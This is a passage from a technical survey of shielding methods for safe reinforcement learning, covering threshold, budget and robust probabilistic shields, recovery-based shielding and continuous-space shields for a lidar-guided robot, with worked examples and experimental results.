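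A game ends only when Pac-Man has eaten all the dots or a ghost has caught him, so the same table gives the number of violations. With the shield on, the ghosts caught him in 16% of the games in the smallest maze, in 60% with two ghosts, in 93% with three, and in almost all with four. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield with a ten-step horizon cannot stop three or four ghosts from encircling him before he finishes the game.

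A shortcut in the computation may have contributed. To save time, the model checker calculates the risk from each ghost separately and combines the results as if they were independent, so risks p and q become p + q − pq. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost at each end. He could escape the left ghost by running right and the right ghost by running left, so each risk looks small when computed alone. But he cannot do both, so the combined figure understates the danger when he is trapped.

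The second experiment replaced the maze with a warehouse in which forklifts carry packages from the shelves to a single exit. The agent controlled one forklift and earned 20 points for loading each package and another 20 for delivering it. As in the maze, the bonus and the penalty at the end were 500 points each. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic is heaviest.

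| Crossings shielded | Average score | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding further crossings had very little effect. A few well-chosen crossings give most of the benefit, which helps when computing time is limited. But even with eight shielded crossings, 29% of runs ended early, which happens only when the forklift crashes.

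### Computing risks on the way to the next decision

The shield for the largest maze took hours because the model checker analysed every decision the agent might ever face, most of which never arise. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, compute the risks while the agent is running. They use the fact that many agents make real decisions only now and then. A robot that has entered a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the far end, and the shield can use that time:

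1. When the agent enters a corridor, the program builds a small MDP. It covers every position the other agents could reach before the agent arrives at the next crossing, and a fixed number of turns after that.
2. The model checker computes the risk of each corridor that leads on from the crossing.
3. When the agent arrives, the shield blocks the corridors that fail the threshold rule.

If another agent makes a choice in the meantime, the program can repeat the computation with one uncertainty fewer.

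Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake tries to finish its own apples first, and a snake that collides loses. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every measured computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second and the worst case was about three seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon but depended little on the length of the snakes. Longer snakes can lie on the map in exponentially more ways, and a shield computed in advance would have to cover all of them.

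A simple Q-learning agent, trained with a shield and a horizon of 15 steps, lost no training games through a collision. With the shield still on after training, it won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained and run without a shield won 54.

An extended version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), adds a fixed limit as an alternative to the ratio. The shield permits every action whose risk is at most λ, or only the safest action if none qualifies. For one agent, which concentrated on collecting apples, a limit of 1% gave slightly lower scores during training than a limit of 50%. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight danger of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

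The extended version also tests removing the shield. The learner was now a neural network, rewarded for cutting off the other snake. Trained without a shield, it won 870 of 1,000 games on its own and 913 with a shield added. Trained behind a shield with a 1% limit, it won 906 games with the shield in place but only 698 without it. Penalising the agent for every blocked action during training raised its unshielded wins from 698 to 776, still well below 870. A policy trained behind a shield therefore still needs the shield after training.

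Online shielding has no worst-case bound on computation time, so the agent may reach a crossing before the shield has finished computing. The method is therefore suitable only where the agent can wait. Because the horizon is short, the agent can also enter a region in which every action is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points, which makes such traps rarer but does not rule them out.

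### Risk per action and risk per run

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. If an agent accepts a 1% chance of harm at each of 100 independent steps, the chance that it comes to harm at some point is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

To keep the risk of the whole run at 5%, the risk at each step could be only about 0.05%. The exact figure is different in Pac-Man because the steps are not independent and the shield's ten-step forecasts overlap. But the threshold rule doesn't track the risks the agent has already taken, so they can still add up over the run.

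Jansen and colleagues calculate an action's risk by assuming that the agent makes the safest choices afterwards, but their shield also permits other choices. They acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability. They suggest a more cautious calculation that assumes the worst possible choices follow and compares the resulting risk with a fixed limit. A shield based on this calculation may leave the agent without any permitted action.

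An example from Heck and colleagues shows the gap precisely. A robot has to cover three stretches of road. On each of the first two, it can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash or a detour with no risk. The third stretch has no detour and always carries a 10% chance of a crash. The operator accepts a total risk of 20%.

| First stretch | Second stretch | Total risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|
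| detour | detour | 10% |
| shortcut | detour | 19% |
| detour | shortcut | 19% |
| shortcut | shortcut | 27.1% |

The robot may therefore take either shortcut, but not both. At each stretch, the lowest possible risk is 0.1, and the risk of taking the shortcut and then playing safe is 0.19. With δ = 0.5, the ratio rule permits both shortcuts, which together exceed the risk limit. With δ = 0.6, it blocks both, although one would be acceptable. No value of δ works, because whether the second shortcut is acceptable depends on whether the robot took the first. A shield that bounds the risk of a run without blocking too much generally needs memory.

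### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The water tank's shield combined correctness with minimal interference. Heck and colleagues prove that shields for probabilistic limits cannot always have the corresponding two properties. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield both keeps every policy within the limit and leaves alone every policy that already respects it.

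Their proof essentially uses a fair coin toss. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the agent can then choose a harmless action or one that certainly causes harm. The total probability of harm may not exceed 50%. A policy that causes harm only after heads, or only after tails, has a risk of 50% and is acceptable, but a policy that causes harm after both has a risk of 100% and is not.

Suppose the coin lands on heads and the agent picks the harmful action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the harmful action only after heads. If the shield permits it, the shield must block the harmful action after tails to stop the policy that takes it in both cases. But that interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the harmful action only after tails. The shield cannot avoid this because it observes only one run, while the probability of harm depends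 on all the runs that could have happened. This problem does not arise when the limit is zero, because a single harmful run then shows that a policy exceeds the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore define shields that give up part of one property. Let V_min(s) be the lowest achievable probability of harm from state s, and Q_min(s, a) the same probability if the agent first takes action a. Their optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has chosen to take:

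Σ (probability of reaching this point) × (Q_min(s, a) − V_min(s)).

The optimistic shield permits an action as long as the total stays within the limit minus V_min of the starting state. On the three stretches of road, this budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, since the robot reaches the second stretch with a probability of 0.9. The total would exceed the budget, so the shield correctly blocks the second shortcut. In the coin example, the shield permits the harmful action on both sides, because it evaluates each side as if the agent would have behaved well on the other, and each action uses exactly the budget of 0.5. The shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it permits some unacceptable ones.

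The pessimistic shield assumes instead that the agent would have made the worst choices on every path the run did not take. It blocks all risky choices until the agent has taken enough safe ones to keep the total probability of harm within the limit under that assumption. In the road example, it forces the robot to take the first detour and then permits the second shortcut. The shield guarantees the limit for every policy, but in the coin example it blocks the harmful action on both sides. In the experiments, it was hardly more permissive than a worst-case shield.

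### Shields that bound the risk of a run, and what they cost

The shields that Heck and colleagues call saturated lie between these two. A saturated shield keeps every policy within the limit, and permitting any further policy would break that guarantee. In the coin example, one saturated shield permits the harmful action after heads and another permits it after tails. Neither is better than the other, so a person or procedure has to decide where to allow the acceptable risk. The paper proves that a saturated shield always exists but gives no general algorithm for computing one.

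It does give a method of approaching one, starting from a shield that permits only the safest actions. The program goes through a record of the choices an agent selected in particular situations, each stored with its full history. It permits a choice if the highest risk any policy could then reach stays within the limit, and otherwise rejects it. The shield is therefore safe after every entry. The order of the entries matters because permitting a useless risk early can leave too little room within the limit for a useful one later.

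The same procedure can run while the agent is working. The shield then blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may permit it from the next run onwards. This delay is necessary because a shield that updated itself during a run would permit the harmful action after whichever side of the coin came up, making the total risk 100%.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on the corridor with the pit, a power-management problem, and small and large versions of a drone-delivery task. The table shows their results for the reward-seeking agent with a limit of 20%. The first figure in each cell is the probability of harm, and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

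| Environment | No shield | Worst-case shield | Threshold on the difference in risk | Built online, with memory | Built in advance, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% / all | 0% / 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 94% | 12.5% / 74% |
| Power management | 47.9% / all | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / all | 6.2% / 87% | 15.5% / 92% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% / all | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / all | 16.0% / 54% | 5.4% / 24% |
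| Large drone task | 91.2% / all | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% | 0% / 16% |

The threshold column uses a variant that limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest achievable risk. The original ratio rule permitted no risky choice in any of these environments because each has a policy with zero risk. The variant exceeded the limit in two of the four cases. In the large drone task, it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the guaranteed shields, but its construction did not guarantee that result.

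The shields with memory stayed within the limit in every environment and were far more permissive than the worst-case shield in three of the four. They needed moderate computing resources at this scale. The online version used between 72 and 432 megabytes of additional memory, compared with at most about 11 for the worst-case shield, and still answered at least 700 queries a second. It slows down as runs get longer because it has to store and search longer histories. In the power-management problem, the shield without memory took up far less space and was even slightly more permissive. In the large drone task, it was no better than the worst-case shield.

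Researchers can also add the information a shield lacks to the states of the MDP. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) do this in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and prove a bound on the probability of harm that holds both during and after training. Like the guarantees of Heck and colleagues, this bound requires known transition probabilities, at least for the part of the environment that affects safety. Counting ghost moves in a few small mazes gives only estimates of those probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) does without the model and adds a measure of risk to the state, but its guarantee depends on how accurately the agent has learned to estimate risk. Its theoretical results also focus on environments without randomness.

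## Environments with unknown probabilities: shields built from samples

In the Pac-Man example, the estimate of 0.75 for a ghost's move came from only 40 observations, so the true probability could easily be 0.6 or 0.9. A shield that treats 0.75 as exact may permit actions that exceed its risk limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range and computes a shield that works for every value in the range.

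Their model is a robust MDP, which has a set of probability distributions over next states, P(s, a), for each state and action, where an ordinary MDP has only one distribution. It can be seen as a game in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary adversary picks a distribution from the set. A policy stays within a risk limit only if it does so against every adversary. If each set contains every distribution over the possible next states, the adversary is as powerful as the environment in the water tank's game. Data shrink the sets towards a single distribution each, which would make the model an ordinary MDP.

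### From samples to intervals

For each action in each state, the method takes N samples, counts how often each next state occurs, and computes an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. Statisticians call such estimates "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The simplest formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use for a similar shield. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value lies within

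η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the observed frequency. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05, so for the ghost with 40 observations the interval runs from 0.54 to 0.96.

Suppose an action led to a crash in 2% of samples. After 1,000 samples, the margin is 0.043 and the upper bound on the risk is about 0.063. Taking a hundred times as many samples makes the margin ten times smaller, so after 100,000 samples it is 0.0043 and the upper bound is about 0.024.

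Suppose a shield permits an action only if the upper bound on its crash probability is at most 5%. The agent can choose among actions A, B and C, which have observed crash rates of 0%, 2% and 4%.

| Samples per action | Upper bound for A | Upper bound for B | Upper bound for C | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.081 | 0.101 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.083 | A |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.034 | 0.054 | A, B |
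| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.044 | A, B, C |

A shield that used the observed rates directly would permit all three actions from the start. With 500 samples, the cautious shield blocks even an action that has never caused a crash.

These margins hold for one transition at a time. To be 95% confident that all intervals in a model are correct at once, the designer has to divide the 5% chance of error among them. With 10,000 transitions, the margin after 1,000 samples grows from 0.043 to 0.080. It less than doubles because the formula depends only on the logarithm of δ.

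Hoeffding's inequality also gives loose bounds for rare events. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution. For 20 crashes in 1,000 samples, its upper bound on the crash probability is about 0.031, compared with 0.063 from Hoeffding's inequality.

No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible, so the method needs some prior knowledge of what can happen, as the designer of a hand-built abstraction does. In one version, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the graph of the MDP is known, which shows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In the other, they assume only that every possible transition has at least a given minimum probability. If that minimum is 1% and the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than 99%, less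 than 1% remains, so no other next state is possible.

### The worst case within the intervals

The program combines the robust MDP with the automaton for the safety formula, as in the tank's game, and computes a bound β on the risk in each combined state. In states where the formula is already violated, β is 1. Elsewhere it satisfies

β(s) = min over actions a of max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′).

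This is the calculation from the Pac-Man shield, with an added maximum for the adversary and without the ten-step horizon. The program applies the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

The adversary cannot set every probability to its upper bound, because they must add up to 1. To find the worst distribution, the program can give each next state its lower bound and then assign the remaining probability to the riskiest states first. Suppose an action leads to a pit, a ledge or the floor:

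| Next state | Risk from there | Observed frequency | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pit | 1 | 0.02 | 0–0.06 | 0.06 |
| ledge | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.11–0.19 | 0.15 |
| floor | 0 | 0.83 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.79 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.90. Of the remaining 0.10, 0.06 goes to the pit and 0.04 to the ledge. The action's worst-case risk is 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.105, compared with 0.065 under the observed frequencies.

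### A budget for violations

To limit the risk of the whole run, the shield keeps a violation budget y, which starts at the permitted risk p. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a new budget v(s′) to each possible next state. The shield permits the choice if

- every v(s′) is at least β(s′) and at most 1, and
- the expected new budget is at most y, even under the worst distribution in P(s, a).

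The agent may also choose randomly between actions, in which case the second condition applies to the average.

With a budget of 0.15, the action in the table is permissible because it needs only 0.105. The agent can distribute the rest, for example by giving the floor a budget of 0.048 and the ledge 0.348. It may then take further small risks on the floor.

The shield works because the budget limits the probability of a violation to p. In a violated state β is 1, so the budget must also be 1. The probability of a violation therefore cannot exceed the expected budget, which starts at p and never grows.

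This design avoids the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because the agent in their coin example would have to set its risk budgets for heads and tails before the toss. With a permitted risk of 50%, it can assign a budget of 1 to heads and 0 to tails, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound, meaning that every policy it permits keeps the risk within p against every adversary. An agent that has followed the shield so far also always has a permitted way to continue. Both results require β in the initial state to be at most p.

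The shield is also optimal in the sense that for every policy that is safe in the robust MDP, some permitted policy earns the same return. If the program only approximates β, the return may be slightly lower. When the shield works on a simplified model, the theorem also requires that the sequence of simplified states determine the sequence of real ones. The coins in Pac-Man meet this condition because his path determines which coins are left.

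Both theorems hold for the real environment if the true probabilities lie within the learned intervals, and "with high confidence" refers to this condition. With a 5% risk limit and 95% confidence, sampling produces intervals that miss a true probability at most 5% of the time, and when the intervals are correct, the chance that a run ends in a violation is at most 5%. If the intervals are wrong, the risk may exceed 5% in every run that uses the resulting shield. Counting both sources of failure, the chance of a violation in a single run is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 9.8%.

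The resulting policy is only approximately optimal in the real environment, because a policy that is safe there may be unsafe under the worst-case probabilities within the intervals. It approaches the optimum as the intervals shrink.

### Experiments with the robust shield

The researchers tested two versions each of three tasks: managing a data buffer, crossing a slippery grid with bombs, and collecting coins as Pac-Man with one ghost. The permitted risk was 5% in ordinary Pac-Man, 1% in a version of the grid where an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps, and a lenient 50% in the other four environments. The learned models had an overall confidence of 95% and used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. For the grid, which has 225 cells and five actions, the maximum is 22.5 million samples in total.

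The experiments compared the robust shield with one built from the true probabilities and one that treated observed frequencies as exact. The robust shield met the risk limit wherever it could be built. With few samples, it stayed well below the limit and earned less reward, and in slippery Pac-Man the intervals were at first too wide for a robust shield to exist. As the number of samples increased, its return approached that of the shield built from the true probabilities. The shield based on observed frequencies often earned a high return but frequently exceeded the limit at small and moderate sample sizes, which is direct evidence that the intervals are needed.

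Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the team repeated training three times. This is enough to reveal a shield that fails often, but not to confirm that any single policy stays within a 1% limit. The implementation also loses part of the proven optimality, because it adds the same amount to every next state, up to a maximum of 1, instead of letting the agent distribute its budget freely. In the coin example, the agent could cause harm with probability one half after either heads or tails, but could not reserve its whole budget for heads.

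### RECREG: handing control to a recovery policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler decision rule. The method enforces regular safety properties, which are those whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise. They include every safety property that LTL can express and some that it cannot.

RECREG trains two policies. The task policy maximises reward, while the backup policy minimises the probability of ever violating the property. At step t the task policy proposes an action, and the shield estimates the risk of taking it and following the backup policy from then on. If this risk is below a limit ε_t, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The limits for all steps must add up to at most ε, the permitted risk for the run. Goodall and Belardinelli find an equal split across the steps too conservative and in practice carry unused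 risk forward.

Their first theorem is not quite right. It bounds the violation probability by ε whenever the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ε. Suppose ε is 10% and the run has ten steps, each with a limit of 1%. The first step carries an unavoidable 9% risk, so the backup policy takes over. At each of the next nine steps, the agent can take a shortcut with a 0.9% risk or a detour with none. The shield permits all nine shortcuts, and the total risk is 16%. The proof counts the backup policy's initial risk only in runs where the task policy never acts. It works if the sum of that initial risk and the step limits is at most ε.

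RECREG has three modes. The exact mode uses the known transition probabilities, so it can check risks correctly from the first step. The model-based mode estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience, and the model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly, much as Q-learning learns returns. All three assume that if an action is too risky, the danger appears within a fixed number of steps. This is plausible for a submarine with a limited oxygen supply, but less so for ghosts slowly surrounding the agent.

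The table gives the share of safe episodes and the average return in three environments. The figures for the two learning modes come from the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Environment | Required safety | No shield | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data buffer | 96% | 0% / −0.02 | 95.1% / −21.4 | 98.5% / −22.9 | 96.1% / −21.7 |
| Lava bridge | 95% | 36.8% / 0.30 | 100% / 1.00 | 99.8% / 1.00 | 99.8% / 1.00 |
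| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 39.6% / 0.99 | 99.7% / 1.00 | 98.4% / 0.06 | 89.4% / 0.91 |

On the bridge, agents that had to learn the risks performed almost as well as the agent that knew them exactly. In Pac-Man, where reaching the food gives a return of 1, the exact mode was safe and nearly always reached it. The model-based agent almost never reached the food, and the ghost caught the model-free agent in about one episode in ten. The same decision rule therefore failed only when the agent had to estimate the risks. Checking the estimated model exactly also slowed the Pac-Man agent from about 2,600 steps per second to 250.

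Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG's exact mode with the 2025 shield of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, from which the robust shield takes its budget. RECREG earned a higher return in all four environments tested. They attribute this to the budget shield's large set of choices, which makes learning harder. An agent may therefore fail to find the best safe policy even if its shield permits that policy in theory.

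In another test, on the Atari game Seaquest, a neural network replaced the tables. The rule was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG cut the violation rate by 86% compared with the same learning algorithm without a shield, without reducing reward. However, a guarantee in this setting requires the learned model to be accurate.

### Who keeps the agent safe while it collects data?

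Certifying an action requires sampling it, and some of the samples end in harm. With Hoeffding's inequality, an action with an observed risk of 2% needs about 2,050 samples to be certified under a 5% risk limit, and about 41 of them end in a crash. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, 250 samples with five crashes would be enough, though even five crashes may be unacceptable in a real car.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid these crashes by sampling from a simulator, so the shield is ready before the agent starts to learn. The simulator only has to reproduce the part of the environment that matters for safety. But the 95% confidence applies to the simulator's probabilities, and more simulated steps can't show whether a real road is more slippery than the simulated one.

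Galesloot and colleagues use real data that an existing policy has already collected. They assume this baseline policy is safe, so safety during data collection depends on whoever was in charge, such as a human operator. Their shield blocks actions whose worst-case risk is too high, and where an action is rare in the data, the learning algorithm copies the baseline's probability of choosing it. On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. However, a careful baseline rarely tries risky actions, so the data provide little evidence about which of them are acceptable.

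RECREG's learning modes have no equivalent protection. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the safety check "may be wrong at first". In the model-based mode, the guarantee begins only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. With the constants in their proof and the settings of their experiments, the agent would need roughly 38 billion visits to each state-action pair on the lava bridge, a grid of 400 cells. Training runs of a few hours at about 1,000 steps per second are far too short for that, so the theorem does not guarantee the good experimental results on the bridge. In the model-free mode, the guarantee holds only in the limit. The convergence proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including actions that a working shield should block.

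An earlier paper by Goodall and Belardinelli, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), starts from a region of states certified as safe. The agent may leave this region only if, according to a statistical model of the dynamics, a backup policy can bring it back within a fixed number of steps. This protects the agent better during exploration, but someone must first provide the safe region and a controller that can stay inside it.

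*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that assumes a known graph and recomputes the shield as the agent explores and collects data. Before any data are collected, nearly every probability is possible, so a robust shield behaves much like a worst-case shield over its planning horizon. If no action is safe enough, the shield permits those whose estimated safety is close to the best available. Without data, all the risky actions may look equally bad, in which case this fallback permits them all.

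Even when a robust shield protects the agent, it can prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to refine the shield's risk estimates. In Brorholt and colleagues' example, an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action. The agent then gathers no more data on that action, so the shield may keep blocking it even if the true risk is 10%. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits the action, which lets the agent collect more data but exposes it to a risk that may be as high as 30%.

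## A mobile robot and tool-using language models: shields without a finite state space

The shields in the previous sections all work through a finite list of states and actions, but a mobile robot measures distances as real numbers and chooses its speed and turning rate from continuous ranges. The winning-region algorithm can't examine infinitely many states one by one, and it might never stop.

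A designer can make the list finite again by dividing each measurement into intervals, but k intervals in each of n dimensions produce kⁿ cells. The water tank needed 100 intervals for its single dimension. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that receives 30 numbers at each step. Of these, 23 are distance readings from a lidar, a laser scanner, and the others give the robot's position and orientation and the location of its target. A collision shield could ignore the target, much as the Pac-Man shield ignores the dots, but ten intervals for each of the 23 readings would still produce 10²³ cells. Two intervals, "near" and "far", would produce only 8.4 million, but the shield would then have to treat every "near" obstacle as if it were at the closest distance in the interval.

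### Constraints instead of labels

The alternative is to keep the real numbers and separate only the cases that the specification treats differently. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses an extension of LTL in which the basic statements are arithmetic constraints, such as y > 9, instead of labels such as *lava*. A "theory" here is a kind of arithmetic, such as that of the whole numbers or the real numbers, and it determines when a constraint is true. The temporal operators keep their usual meaning.

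Their running example has an input x from the environment, an output y from the agent, and two rules:

- *G(x < 10 → X (y > 9))*: after an input below 10, the next output must be above 9.
- *G(x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x)*: if the input is 10 or more, the output must not exceed it.

Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the agent's outputs are 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four outputs comply. The fifth must be above 9 because the previous input was 5, and at most 10 because the current input is 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10, the only whole number that satisfies both rules.

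There are infinitely many possible inputs, but the rules contain only three constraints: x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. A procedure called Boolean abstraction works out, for each input, which combinations of truth values for these constraints the agent can bring about.

| Input (whole number) | Combinations the agent can choose from |
|---|---|
| 8 or less | only y > 9 true; only y ≤ x true; both false |
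| 9 | only y > 9 true; only y ≤ x true |
| 10 or more | both true; only y > 9 true; only y ≤ x true |

When the input x is 10 or more, the agent cannot make both constraints false, because no number is both at most 9 and greater than x. All inputs in the same row give the agent the same options, so the environment effectively has three moves. The result is an ordinary LTL game, which existing algorithms can solve. The agent can win this game exactly when it can satisfy the original rules.

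The amount of computation now depends on the length of the specification rather than the precision of a grid. Three constraints allow 8 combinations of truth values, and so 256 sets of combinations. Only three of those sets occur here, but in the worst case the number of sets grows doubly exponentially with the number of constraints. The method also needs a theory in which a program can decide every statement of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, …". Linear arithmetic over whole numbers and non-linear arithmetic over real numbers both qualify.

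At run time, the shield finds the row for the current input and checks whether the agent's output produces a combination in the winning region. If it does not, the shield finds an output that does by using a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. The designer can ask the solver for the output closest to the agent's proposal. If the last input was below 10, the current input is 12 and the agent proposes 14, the permitted whole numbers are 10, 11 and 12, so the solver returns 12. With real numbers, a closest value may not exist; for example, no real number above 9 is closest to 7.

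Rodríguez and colleagues also offer shields that need less computation but interfere more than necessary. One version is still correct, but it drops the first row of the table and treats all inputs below 10 like 9, which leaves the agent fewer options. If the input is 0 and no earlier input restricts the output, an output of 2 breaks neither rule, but this shield blocks 2 because that output makes both constraints false.

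The new shields took 0.157 milliseconds on average to compute an output on 13 specifications from an earlier method, which averaged 0.557 milliseconds and handled only linear constraints over real numbers. Asking for the closest safe output raised the new shields' average to 0.171 milliseconds.

### Collision rules for a robot

Kim and colleagues apply this logic to a robot that has to reach a target in an unknown space without a map. At each step it turns by some angle and then drives some distance, forwards or backwards. The robot must not turn right if any lidar beam measures a distance at or below that beam's threshold. The thresholds follow from the robot's motion and its largest possible turn, and a matching set applies to left turns.

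The rule for driving forwards applies to every beam that points ahead. If a beam reports a distance l at an angle θ from the robot's sideways axis, measured after the turn, then

if l · |cos θ| ≤ W/2, then d + H < l · |sin θ|.

Here d is the distance to drive, W the width of the robot and H the distance from the lidar to the robot's front edge. The first part tests whether the obstacle lies in the strip the robot will pass through, and the second makes the robot stop before it reaches the obstacle. Suppose the robot is 40 cm wide, H is 10 cm, and a beam at 80° measures 50 cm. The obstacle is about 9 cm to the side, so it is in the robot's way, and it is 49 cm ahead of the lidar, so the robot may drive less than 39 cm. At 45°, the same reading would put the obstacle 35 cm to the side, outside the strip, so it would not limit how far the robot may drive.

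These rules cover only the next step, which is enough if the robot can stop within a step and the obstacles don't move. But a robot that follows them may move back and forth in front of an obstacle until its time runs out. Another rule therefore forbids repeating an action in roughly the same position and orientation while the earlier occurrence is still in the shield's memory. This rule uses a grid, but only to compare the current position and action with the stored ones.

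### Checking that a safe action always exists

The loop rule can conflict with the collision rules, since a robot in a corner may already have used up every safe action. Before deployment, Kim and colleagues therefore check that the specification φ is realizable:

for every observation o and every memory h, there is an action a such that φ(a, o, h) is true.

For the tank, the winning-region algorithm solved the game and, in doing so, established that the shield always has a permitted action. Here, a program has to prove this for all real-valued observations at once. Tests are a poor substitute for that proof, as Kim and colleagues showed by running shields that had not been checked this way. They varied how many steps the shield remembers and how finely it divides the actions, and counted how many of 500 episodes included a step where the shield found no permitted action.

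| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 100 steps and 30 cells, the shield always found an action, but the realizability check showed that the shield could still fail to find one. The check can be too strict because it covers situations that the shielded robot could never reach.

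For rules that span several steps, the check may never finish. Such rules need a description of how the robot moves. It is natural to write this with an operator for previous values, so that the current position equals the previous position plus the previous action. But a formula can apply this operator repeatedly to reach back any number of steps, which makes realizability undecidable in general. For a robot on a line, Kim and colleagues replace this description with a forward-looking one. For each of a finite number of regions r, they state that if the current position x plus the action a lies in r, the next position lies in r.

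They call the formulas that can be rewritten in this way the anticipation fragment and prove that realizability is decidable for it. The fragment requires that current values fully determine the next values that matter to the rules. A robot whose wheels slip by a random amount does not meet this condition.

A realizable specification may still be wrong. The specification in the paper's simplest example is meant to keep a robot on a line from going below zero. It forbids steps below −1 whenever the position is below 1, so it allows a step of −0.8 from position 0.5, which ends at −0.3. The correct constraint would have been x + a ≥ 0, where x is the position and a is the step.

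### What happened when the robot ran

Kim and colleagues tested two fully trained agents, two from an earlier stage of training, and one trained agent whose lidar data they withheld. The shield received the lidar data in every case. Each cell shows the percentage of 500 runs that reached the target, then the percentage that ended in a collision.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with closest safe action |
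|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Moderate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Without lidar | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

The collision rules alone made the blind agent safe, but 60% of its runs then ended without reaching the target. Choosing the closest safe action helped this agent most, presumably because the shield corrected it so often. In this task, "closest" means closest in turning rate only. If the optimiser does not find the closest action within a time limit, the shield uses any safe action that the solver returns.

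The 1% of collisions that remained occurred because the proof covers only the lidar readings, and an obstacle can fit between two beams. Kim and colleagues say that more beams would prevent these collisions. In a second environment, where four agents had to keep their distance from one another and all positions were visible, the shield reduced collision rates from 35–49% to zero. Success rates rose from 53–66% to 93–97%, though the unshielded agents in this test had not been trained to avoid collisions.

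### Switching the shield on only where the network may fail

Kim and colleagues list computing time as an open problem. Corsi, Amir and colleagues measured it in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using Particle World, a simple task in which an agent moves around obstacles to a target. Their shield enforced 1,000 formulas and made runs 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5–11% of the agent's actions.

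The obvious saving is to switch the shield off wherever the agent is safe without it, but tests cannot identify those places. The researchers trained more than 250 neural networks and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier, a program that checks a network's behaviour on every input in a region, found dangerous inputs for all of them. Corsi and colleagues therefore combine the shield with a verifier:

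1. A program divides the input space into boxes and tests random inputs from each. It keeps dividing a box until it finds no violation there or gives up and marks the box as unsafe.
2. The verifier tries to prove that the network obeys the rules on every input in each apparently safe box. If it finds a counterexample, the box joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000, into fewer and larger ones that are quicker to search.
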